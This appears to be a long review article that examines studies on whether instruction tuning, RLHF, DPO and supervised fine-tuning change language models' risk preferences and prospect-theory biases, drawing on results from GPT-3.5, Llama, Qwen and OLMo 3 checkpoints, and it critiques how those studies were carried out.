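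The increase from 0.03 in base Mistral to 0.29 in its tuned version was significant. But base Mistral scored 0.31 when its prompt began with a few example choices unrelated to gambles, which only showed the model that it should answer each question with one of the options. The base model could therefore already produce a certainty effect about as strong as its tuned version did in the main test. On this reading, instruction tuning made the effect visible by teaching the model to answer without examples.

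OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced its InstructGPT models, proposed a similar view of tuning in general. Because tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. Tuning could also bring out a bias that the base model already had.

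However, Mistral-Instruct may still have had a stronger certainty effect than the base model with the same prompt. The base model's certainty score was 0.31 with examples in its prompts, while Mistral-Instruct's was 0.29 without them. Mistral-Instruct's score also rose when its prompts contained examples.

Unfamiliarity with the answer format doesn't explain the low scores of the other two families either. Itzhak and colleagues gave davinci and T5 the same kind of examples, and the models' scores stayed low. These base models may have lacked the bias, or their answers may have depended too little on the sums and probabilities to show any preference, consistent or not. If davinci picked the last option here, as it did with consumer products, it would have scored exactly zero.

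There is independent evidence that davinci struggled with instructions. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a range of language tasks and found that on most of them it gave far fewer usable answers when the word "Answer" was removed from the end of the prompt. Examples helped it with tasks that required an unusual format, such as labelling parts of speech, but did little for tasks that required inference. The gamble prompts did end with "Answer:", and the researchers in that study selected davinci's answer from the listed options by likelihood, so they always recorded one. We can't tell from its score of 0.00 whether those answers had anything to do with the gambles.

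### How OpenAI trained the davinci models

The largest increases in the study are in the GPT family, and the claim about RLHF is based only on a comparison of two models in that family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues, using the model index OpenAI published for researchers, describe a more complicated history than the three successive versions of one model that the names suggest.

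| Model | Developed from | Training | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Base model of the GPT-3 series | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME | Not tested |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3, by undocumented steps | Text and computer code; base of the GPT-3.5 series | Not tested |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | 0.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002, as an improved version | PPO with a reward model | 0.67 |

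FeedME was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, which makes it an RLHF model in the strict sense.

The table shows that text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, a different base model from davinci. The training of code-davinci-002 included billions of lines of source code. The increase from 0.00 to 0.24 could therefore come from the FeedME tuning, from the extra training on text and code, or from both. A proper test of instruction tuning would have compared davinci with text-davinci-001, or code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledged that davinci and text-davinci-002 might differ by more than instruction tuning.

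The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is better evidence. Both models belong to the GPT-3.5 series, and the researchers read both models' choices from generated text. The score rose by 0.43, several times the margin of error. A general improvement in ability is not an obvious explanation, because the two models performed about equally well on most of the language tasks that Ye and colleagues tested.

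But human judgments had already shaped text-davinci-002, because labellers selected some of the answers it learned from. Those answers may have come from RLHF models. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about how OpenAI trained the model, quotes Jan Leike, one of the two people credited with OpenAI's announcement. Leike said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. If some of them were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating RLHF output, so it is not an RLHF-free baseline for text-davinci-003.

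OpenAI also published too little about the two models' training data to rule out other differences between them. Itzhak and colleagues wrote in their results that RLHF amplifies biases, but conceded in their limitations that they could not tell whether RLHF alone was responsible. The certainty effect was much stronger in text-davinci-003 than in its predecessor, and RLHF is a plausible cause.

At the time, many readers assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The 2022 announcement described RLHF, then added in a footnote that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method". The forum post was a correction by someone who had spent months attributing the model's odd behaviour to RLHF.

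*An Unexpected GPT-3 Decision in a Simple Gamble*, another forum post, reports an informal test of text-davinci-002. The model had to say whether raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 5% or from 5% to 10% was the better improvement. Both add the same expected value. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function, the first increase adds about 0.13 to the weight of the prize and the second only about 0.05, so someone who weighs probabilities as the students in their study did would prefer the first. The model assigned over 90% probability to the second answer. A commenter made the same mistake of blaming RLHF for this confidence, though OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. The question also listed the model's preferred option last, so the result may reflect option order. If the result is genuine, text-davinci-002 gave extra weight to certainty, as people do, but not to the change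 from impossible to possible.

Nobody can now settle these questions by rerunning the test, because OpenAI scheduled all three text-davinci models for retirement on January 4, 2024, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Itzhak and colleagues shorten text-davinci-002 to "DaVinci-002", but OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a later base model, offered to replace the original GPT-3 base models. Anyone who used it to check the 0.24 figure would be testing a model with no instruction tuning.

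### The decoy effect and belief bias

Itzhak and colleagues tested two other biases, and the results help to explain the base models' low scores. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third product makes people more likely to choose the target, the product that beats it. A model that ignored the products would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. The two decoy scores for davinci were −0.15 and −0.17, which fits a model that always picks the last option and is not evidence of a reversed bias. The tuned models' scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.24, with no consistent direction. The pattern was much clearer for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. On invalid arguments, the base models scored between 0.03 and 0.05 and their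 tuned versions between 0.31 and 0.65. Within the davinci series, however, the models that were better at the logic also had higher bias scores. A model has to understand an argument well enough to be misled by it, so some of the increase probably reflects better comprehension, and the same could be true of the increase on the gambles.

### Later tests on base and tuned models

A later experiment with the open model OLMo gave the reverse result (see "Experiments that change the fine-tuning data"), so the increase that Itzhak and colleagues found does not always occur.

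*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet most people would pay only a modest sum to play. The game measures how much a chooser will pay for one risky prospect and has no condition in which an outcome becomes certain, so the results can't confirm or contradict the earlier scores. However, the comparison tests whether instruction tuning shifts choices under risk in a consistent direction.

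In the original game, with models answering directly, the bid was the same after tuning in 17 of 28 comparisons, lower in 4 and higher in 7. These counts were identical at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 but varied with the prompt. When the game had a limit of 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 bids at temperature 0 were the same after tuning. When the prompt specified how much money the player had, only 9 were the same, while 13 were lower and 6 were higher.

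## Risk attitudes across families of base and tuned models

Tuning could change a model's willingness to take risks without changing its certainty effect. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, looked for such a change using a questionnaire and thousands of choices between gambles. They compared two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with the companies' own tuned "Instruct" versions. The Instruct models were slightly more cautious on the questionnaire, and their choices between gambles were easier to predict, but neither result is evidence about loss aversion.

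### A risk questionnaire

The questionnaire was the Grable and Lytton scale, 13 multiple-choice questions that financial planners use to assess how much risk a person will tolerate. One question asks a game-show contestant to choose between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The cash scores 1 point and the last gamble scores 4, so a higher total indicates more willingness to take risks. Wang and colleagues wrote five neutral prompts, five that told the model to be cautious (for example, to play a retiree on a fixed income) and five that told it to be aggressive (for example, to play a venture capitalist). They ran each prompt 20 times.

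| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Aggressive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 9.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 27.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 20.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 28.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 8.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 9.92 |

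With neutral prompts, the Instruct version scored about 2 points lower than the base model for Llama and about 4 points lower for Qwen. Scores of 23 to 28 are average on this scale, so both Instruct models stayed at or near the average. The paper reports no significance test for these differences.

They described all six models as risk-neutral under neutral prompts, but an average score on this scale does not mean a model is risk-neutral. On the game-show question, a risk-neutral chooser would take the 5% chance of $100,000, which has the highest expected value of the four options ($5,000), and would get the maximum score for that question. Random answers can also produce an average total. Each question has two to four options, so guessing would earn an average of 1.5 to 2.5 points per question, or 19.5 to 32.5 in total. All six models' scores under neutral prompts are in that range.

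The base models' scores rose with aggressive instructions and fell with cautious ones, so the models were not simply guessing. The difference between the aggressive and cautious scores was nearly three times as large for Llama-Instruct as for base Llama, and about 1.4 times as large for Qwen-Instruct as for base Qwen, as we would expect of models tuned to follow instructions. A tuned model's risk attitude therefore depends heavily on the role it is given. Changing the role moved scores by 27 or 29 points, compared with differences of 2 to 4 points under neutral prompts.

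### More predictable choices

Wang and colleagues generated two sets of 10,000 questions, each offering a choice between two lotteries. In one set, the two lotteries had the same expected value but differed in risk. In the other, the expected values usually differed too. They then fitted ten formulas for the value of money, including prospect theory's value function, using the logistic choice rule with a sensitivity parameter β, and measured how often each fitted formula predicted the model's choices on new questions. The table gives the accuracy of the best formula for each model.

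| Model | Different expected values | Same expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 55.6% |

Higher accuracy means the model's choices follow some consistent rule more closely. The rule could be maximizing expected value or always taking the safer lottery, and a formula can predict either perfectly. Accuracy can also rise without any change in the model's preferences. Suppose every pair of lotteries differed by the same amount of utility. A model whose choices were 69.6% predictable would become 93.9% predictable if its β rose to about 3.3 times its original value, because it would make fewer random choices.

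None of the lotteries involved a loss. Each had an average payout between $100 and $1,000, and both prizes were above zero. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies only losses, so it had no effect on any prediction. With gains alone, prospect theory's value function is the same as a simple power formula, x^α, which was also tested. The two predicted 56.0% and 55.8% of Llama-Instruct's choices. The fitting procedure also assumed at the start that λ was probably near 2. With no losses in the data, it would have returned a λ of about 2 for any model, which would look like human loss aversion even though it came only from the starting assumption.

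The fits do contain some information about risk aversion over gains, at least for Llama-Instruct. Its best formula was Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time. For a single lottery, it ranks the options by their certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is worth as much as the lottery:

C = (Σ p × x^(1 − a))^(1 / (1 − a))

Here p is the probability of each prize x, and a is the degree of risk aversion. When a is zero, C is the expected value. For Llama-Instruct, the estimate of a was 3.53, with a 94% interval from 3.42 to 3.64. At the estimated value, an even chance of $100 or $200 is worth about $123, below its expected value of $150. A 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140 is worth about $127. The second lottery is therefore worth more under the formula, although its expected value is $22 lower.

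We don't know how risk averse base Llama was, so we can't conclude from its low estimate of a (0.91) that tuning made the model more risk averse. The 10,000 questions hardly changed the fitting procedure's starting assumption about a, which had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The final estimate for base Llama had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.59.

The accuracy figures also depend on the fitting procedure. Another formula on the list, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), ranks single lotteries in the same order as Epstein–Zin when the risk-aversion parameters are equal. Yet CRRA predicted only 55.8% of Llama-Instruct's choices, against 93.9% for Epstein–Zin. The likely cause is the scale of the utilities, since a difference in preferences can't explain the gap. With a risk aversion of 3.53, the CRRA utilities of $100 and $200 differ by only about 0.000003,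 so a clear choice between them requires a very large β, and the procedure's starting assumptions favoured small values. The accuracy of the best formula is therefore only a rough measure of how orderly a model's choices are.

The Qwen results are less reliable. On the questions with different expected values, Wang and colleagues listed the accuracy of seven formulas for each model. For six of the seven, the figures for base Qwen and Qwen-Instruct are identical to two decimal places. This is very unlikely to have happened by chance, so the published table probably contains a copying error. The increase from 74.9% to 82.7% comes from the seventh formula, CRRA. On the questions with the same expected value, the best accuracy did not increase. The evidence that tuning makes choices more orderly therefore comes mainly from the two Llama models.

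Even for that pair, the prompts differed. The researchers gave the Instruct models chat-style prompts with explicit roles and used another format for models they considered untuned, so some of the base model's disorder could come from its prompt.

### Which models were "RLHF-aligned"

According to the paper's abstract, the formulas fitted instruction-tuned models well but not "pre-trained and RLHF-aligned" models. The RLHF label seems to refer to the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper's list of models does not identify any of the six as RLHF-aligned, and the main text attributes the same poor fits to "the non-instruction-aligned and the reasoning models". The result therefore probably doesn't show that RLHF makes choices less orderly than instruction tuning does.

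That label fits neither of them. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's output, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, the model it imitates here, is known for reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, which is closer to RLVR than to RLHF. The test may also have caused the distilled model's low accuracy of 60.1%. Wang and colleagues allowed every model only 50 tokens for its answer, too few for a model that normally reasons at length before choosing. They noted that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning and gave no final answer.

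The paper calls Qwen2.5-Math-7B instruction-tuned, but it is probably a base model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) lists it as the base for a separate model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy of 73.7% was between those of base Llama and base Qwen, and it responded even less than base Llama to aggressive and cautious prompts.

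The two Instruct models have had more than instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to align with human preferences. Shapira and colleagues class both models as "aligned", their term for models that have typically had supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF or DPO. If RLHF or DPO made choices disorderly, these two models should have been harder to predict than their bases. The profiling results compare base models with finished chat models, so they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF or DPO. In the second half of their paper, Wang and colleagues test what tuning can do more directly by training the models on chosen utility functions (see "Experiments that change the fine-tuning data").

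### Predicting what people choose

Shapira and colleagues tested many more models, in 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families, and measured which member of each pair better predicted human decisions. For each decision, they gave the model a description of the situation and rescaled its probabilities for the listed answers to add up to 1. The model whose probabilities had the higher correlation with people's choices counted as the better predictor. They left out a pair if either model gave the listed answers less than 80% of its total probability, or if both models had correlations below 0.3.

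The main data were 10,050 decisions from multi-round games in which people bargained, negotiated a price, judged a seller's claims or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Base models won 213 comparisons and tuned models won 22. The chat format did not cause this gap, since base models still won five times as often as tuned models when both received plain text, and the ratio was about the same when both received the chat format.

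The result reversed for one-off choices between lotteries, which are much closer to the prospect-theory problems. The lottery data covered 1,001 problems, each answered by about 30 people. A problem might offer a choice between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Tuned models won 62 of the 90 valid comparisons and base models won 28, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance if the pairs are independent.

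The overall count combines families with very different results. In Google's Gemma family, the tuned model had the higher correlation in 10 of 11 pairs. In the Qwen family, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of 32 pairs and the tuned model in 8. The other 3 pairs were tied to two decimal places. The table shows some examples.

| Pair | Correlation with people, base | Correlation with people, tuned |
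|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The tuned models in the table all have correlations close to 0.7, while those of the base models range from 0.19 to 0.81. Tuning may have given the weaker base models the basic ability to compare two lotteries, which would bring them closer to people. The Qwen base models already had this ability, and tuning moved them slightly away from people. The two pairs that Wang and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Base Llama-3.1-8B had a low correlation in the table and became much more orderly with tuning in their tests, while base Qwen2.5-7B was already good at predicting people and became only a little more orderly, if at all.

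Shapira and colleagues argue instead that tuning gives models a "normative bias", meaning that they learn to expect the behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. This would help when people roughly follow theory, as in simple lotteries, and hurt when people bluff and retaliate over many rounds. Some of their other results support this explanation. Tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining games, before there was any history to react to. They also won 57 to 14 on one-off strategic games, where their answers were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic solution. However, all the correlations the paper lists for individual models on these one-off games are below 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with its rule of excluding pairs below 0.3.

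The lottery analysis did not test whether tuned models were closer to maximizing expected value. The correlation between model and human choices can't settle this, because it could rise whether a model moved toward or away from maximizing expected value. If people usually take the lottery with the higher expected value, a model that learns to calculate expected values will match them better, but so will a model that learns to overvalue certainty as people do. The correlation also doesn't measure the average level of risk taking. If people choose the riskier lottery 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in three problems, a model that chooses it 60%, 70% and 80% of the time has a perfect correlation with them, although it takes the riskier lottery 70% of the time on average and they take it 50%.

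Predicting people's choices also differs from making one's own. Asked what most people did in Kahneman and Tversky's first problem, a model should give the sure 3,000 a high probability, even if it would choose the gamble itself. Shapira and colleagues stress this difference and present their study as one of prediction. But their standard prompt described the participant's role and let the model complete the decision, without asking what a person would do. When they explicitly asked for a prediction of a participant's decision in two of the games, base models had 105 wins and tuned models 3, nearly the same as the 101 and 5 with the standard prompt. The lottery correlations may therefore reflect the models' own choices as much as their predictions of people's choices. The paper also does not report results separately for sure outcomes, gains and losses, so it can't show whether tuning strengthened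 any particular prospect-theory pattern.

The pairs also do not always match a tuned model with the base it was trained from, because the only requirement was that the same organization had released both models. CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, for example, is paired with both the general CodeLlama base and a version specialized in Python, and it can't have been trained from both. Reusing one tuned model also means that the comparisons are not fully independent, so the statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than the counts suggest.

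### Risk taking with balloons

An earlier study, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), gave 35 models seven psychology experiments and calculated ten measures of behaviour. To separate the effect of RLHF from other differences between models, it used a regression that predicted these measures from features such as a model's size and training, and grouped fine-tuned models that shared a base. The models, which included GPT-4 and many variants of Llama 2, are now several generations old.

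Averaged over the ten measures, models with RLHF behaved more like people than models without it. Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that they were about twice as close to people on a two-dimensional map of the results, but such maps distort distances. On the original measures, their distance from people was only 11.7% smaller. This average combines risk taking with learning rates, patience, exploration and other behaviour, so a model could become more human-like overall while its risk taking became less human-like.

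The Balloon Analogue Risk Task tested the models' risk taking. The player earns more with each pump of an imaginary balloon and can stop at any time to keep the money, but loses everything earned on that balloon if it pops. Most models either took no risks or never stopped pumping. Llama 2 70B and its chat version were at opposite extremes but earned the same score. Open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones when other features were held equal.

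The large difference between the two Llama models could come from a small effect of tuning on the probability of pumping, because Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to zero. The chat version had received both conversational fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing the pair can't isolate the effect of either one. The regression comparing open-source and proprietary models included no base versions of GPT-4 or Claude, so differences between companies can look like effects of openness or training.

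The balloon task also measures a different kind of risk from prospect-theory gambles, because the player does not know the chance of a pop, whereas in the gambles every probability is given. Stopping early could reflect caution, a high estimate of the danger or a failure to understand the game.

### Fewer human-like reactions to wording

Tuning can also make a model less sensitive to small changes of wording that are known to shift people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with opinion surveys in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* People tend to agree with a leading question, for example, and they respond differently to "not allowed" and "forbidden" although the two mean the same. The researchers wrote a modified version of each of a set of Pew Research Center questions and collected 50 answers per version from nine models. They concluded that models with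 RLHF reacted less to most of these changes than base models did.

Three of the models were versions of Llama 2 70B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model called Solar, and Meta's chat model, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF. The table shows the average change in their answers. A positive number means the answers changed in the same direction as people's do, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

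| Change to the question | Base | Solar (instruction tuning) | Chat (instruction tuning and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | 7.3* | 18.5* | 11.1* |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −42.2* | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Order of answers reversed | 5.1* | −9.7* | −0.5 |
| "Don't know" option added | 2.4* | 1.9* | 1.6* |
| Middle option added or removed | 12.2* | 17.5* | 26.5* |

Sensitivity dropped most for "forbid", but the base model had reacted in the opposite direction to people, so losing that reaction made the tuned models' answers steadier without removing a human bias. The reaction to reversing the order of the answers is a better example of a human-like bias that disappeared. That reaction was much stronger in the smaller base models, at 24.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 45.8 for the 13-billion one, and the chat versions of both reacted in the opposite direction. With the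 middle option, however, all three chat models had a stronger human-like reaction than their bases.

Tjuatja and colleagues attributed these differences to RLHF, but the table gives reason for doubt. Solar, which had only instruction tuning, differed from the base model in the same direction as the chat model for all five changes. Its training data differed from Meta's, so it is not an intermediate stage of the chat model, but its results show that similar changes can occur without RLHF.

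The chat models were also more sensitive to typing errors and scrambled letters, which barely affect people's answers. Where such errors significantly affected both a base model and its chat version, the effect was on average 81% larger for the chat version.

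## Checkpoints taken after each stage of training

Checkpoints saved between the stages of training can show which stage changes a model's choices. The Allen Institute released these for OLMo 3, and Ge and colleagues tested six of its intermediate checkpoints and three of its finished models on gambles. When the questions stated the probabilities, preference tuning made almost no difference to the choices. The largest change between neighbouring checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning. The study did not include the base model, so it can't show what the initial round of fine-tuning did.

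### Three pairs of gambles

The 20 models in the study also included seven commercial ones from 2025 and four versions of Qwen. The 360 people who answered the same problems lived in the United States. All the problems came from three pairs of options.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 33% | 96 at 34% | 33 | 32.64 |
| 5,000 at 80% | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
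| 7 at 10% | 4 at 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared once as gains and once as losses. Someone who maximized expected value would take the chances of winning 100, 5,000 and 4 when the pairs were gains, and the other option in each pair when they were losses.

None of the questions combined a possible gain with a possible loss, so the study doesn't directly test loss aversion. It can't measure the certainty effect either, because no pair of sums appears both with and without a certain outcome. The three pairs can still show how closely a model follows expected value and whether its choices reverse when gains become losses.

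Ge and colleagues asked each model 54 questions. Six stated the probabilities and came from three pairs, each posed as gains and as losses. The other 48 replaced the probabilities with lists of past outcomes. Each question was asked in both option orders and with three different requests for an explanation, which made 324 versions per model. With ten repetitions, each model gave up to 3,240 answers, of which 360 were to questions with stated probabilities.

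They fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to the answers. The exponent of the value curve is σ (the α of the earlier formulas), and γ is the probability-weighting parameter. Choice sensitivity has separate values for gains and losses, because problems with only losses can't separate λ from β. The fitting program searched for values between 0.01 and 1,000. A perfect maximizer of expected value would have σ and γ near 1 and both sensitivities at the upper limit.

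### Results with stated probabilities

OLMo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the formula's predicted choice rates and the observed ones.

| Model | Latest stage | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
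| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | SFT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 309 | 130 | 0.80 |
| | DPO | 0.88 | 0.81 | 320 | 142 | 0.82 |
| | RLVR | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | SFT | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1,000 | 509 | 1.00 |
| | DPO | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| | RLVR | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think | SFT | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| | DPO | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
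| | RLVR | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

DPO barely changed the Instruct model. After RLVR, the model's sensitivity over gains fell by a third and the formula fitted less well, so its choices may have become slightly less orderly. The paper's confidence intervals can't be used to confirm this. Those for β have zero width (309 to 309, for example), probably because the fitting program hardly changed β when it refitted the simulated data.

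The formula also treats a preference for one option position as random choice, so this preference may account for some of the gap in β between the Instruct and Think models.

From SFT onwards, the Think models chose almost exactly as a maximizer of expected value would. Many combinations of σ and γ rank all three pairs by expected value, so the models' σ of 1.33 does not establish a taste for risk. For example, the main results give OpenAI's GPT-5.1 σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, which both lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals (1.28 to 1.35 for σ and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ). Both sets of values still produce the same three rankings.

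The Instruct model's σ of 0.88 is misleading in a different way. It equals the median for Tversky and Kahneman's students, which makes the model look human. But with the students' weighting parameter for gains, 0.61, an 80% chance of 5,000 is worth only 0.83 times as much as a sure 3,500, which implies a clear preference for the sure amount. With the Instruct model's fitted parameters, the two options are worth almost the same.

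Ge and colleagues concluded that neither DPO nor RLVR had a systematic effect. This is informative for the Instruct model, whose choices could have become more or less consistent. The Think models' consistency was already at the limit after SFT, so later training could have lowered it but could not have visibly raised it.

### What supervised fine-tuning did

Because DPO and RLVR changed so little, and both 7B versions come from the same base model, Ge and colleagues hypothesized that SFT is the main source of the difference between the two versions. The order in which the Allen Institute trained the models makes it possible to check part of this hypothesis.

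Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the Instruct version was trained from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, not directly from the base model. That checkpoint came from training the base model on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version's SFT then used about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed, many of them from OpenAI's GPT models.

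The table therefore shows the model before and after one round of SFT. Before training on the Instruct examples, the model had sensitivities of 1,000 and 509, and the formula predicted its choice rates almost perfectly. Afterwards, the sensitivities were 309 and 130 and the correlation was 0.80, so in this case SFT made the model less like a maximizer of expected value. No later stage of either version changed the results for stated probabilities as much.

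However, the model's way of answering may have changed rather than its preferences. A Think model can calculate 0.8 × 5,000 before it chooses, while an Instruct model that replies with a single letter can't write anything down first. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer other tasks without their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 18% on school-level word problems and by 28% on a set of algebra problems. Running the gambles the same way would show whether a Think model still follows expected value when it can't write out the calculation.

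The checkpoints do not include the base model, so the effect of training on the reasoning traces is unknown. Base OLMo 3 might already favour the option with the higher expected value, answer at random, or show strong human-like patterns that this training then removed.

### Gambles shown as past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its results instead of reading the probabilities. To test models for something similar, Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 payoffs. A "70% chance of $100", for example, became a list in which about 70% of the payoffs were $100. The model had to estimate the average from the list instead of multiplying a stated probability by a prize.

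| Model | Latest stage | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | SFT | 2.40 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| | DPO | 1.50 | 1.05 | 2.86 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| | RLVR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 4.80 | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | SFT | 0.78 | 1.04 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 0.61 |
| | DPO | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1,000 | 824 | 0.96 |
| | RLVR | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1,000 | 466 | 1.00 |
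| OLMo-3-32B-Think | SFT | 0.88 | 0.95 | 418 | 355 | 0.95 |
| | DPO | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1,000 | 563 | 0.99 |
| | RLVR | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1,000 | 235 | 0.93 |

These results are much noisier. The 95% interval for the Instruct model's σ after SFT runs from 1.45 to 54.5, and the formula never fits that model well. The results are therefore only weak evidence of steady progress towards expected value, although σ moves towards 1 with each stage and sensitivity over gains more than triples.

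"No systematic effect" is a fair description of DPO across the three series taken together, but the 7B Think model is an exception. Its sensitivity over gains rose from about 22 to the upper limit at that stage, and the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.96. The 95% interval for the earlier sensitivity was 16.5 to 30.5, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The 32B model changed much less at the same stage, perhaps because its choices were already orderly.

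There is a more likely explanation than a change in attitudes to risk. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), the preference pairs for the Think version contrast a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's on reasoning tasks. Training on such pairs could make a small model better at estimating an average from a long list. The test also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. If the SFT checkpoint often reached that limit before choosing, its choice rates would be based on fewer valid answers.

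Lists of outcomes can also misrepresent the gamble. When a gamble has a 10% chance of a prize, about 12% of 20-outcome lists contain no win. Ge and colleagues found that many models chose more rationally with 100 outcomes than with 20, so the length of the list did not cause their confusion. The people in the study followed expected value more closely with lists of outcomes than with stated probabilities, whereas the models did the opposite.

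### Reasoning and conversational models

The contrast between Think and Instruct also appeared among the commercial models. Ge and colleagues correlated the models' choice rates across all the questions and found two groups, one of reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) and one of conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between groups.

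The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximizer, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. No model in either group closely matched people. Claude Haiku came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the human choice rates, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones were. People's choices correlated at 0.14 with expected value, which Ge and colleagues attribute partly to their selection of gambles where people are known to depart from expected value.

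The conversational models' choices were more like people's, but that does not mean the models showed prospect-theory patterns. A model that follows expected value less closely can match people slightly better just because people don't follow it either. The models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

### Whether mathematical training explains the split

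Ge and colleagues argue that training in mathematical reasoning separates the two groups. Their evidence is three pairs of open models.

| Model | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
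| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

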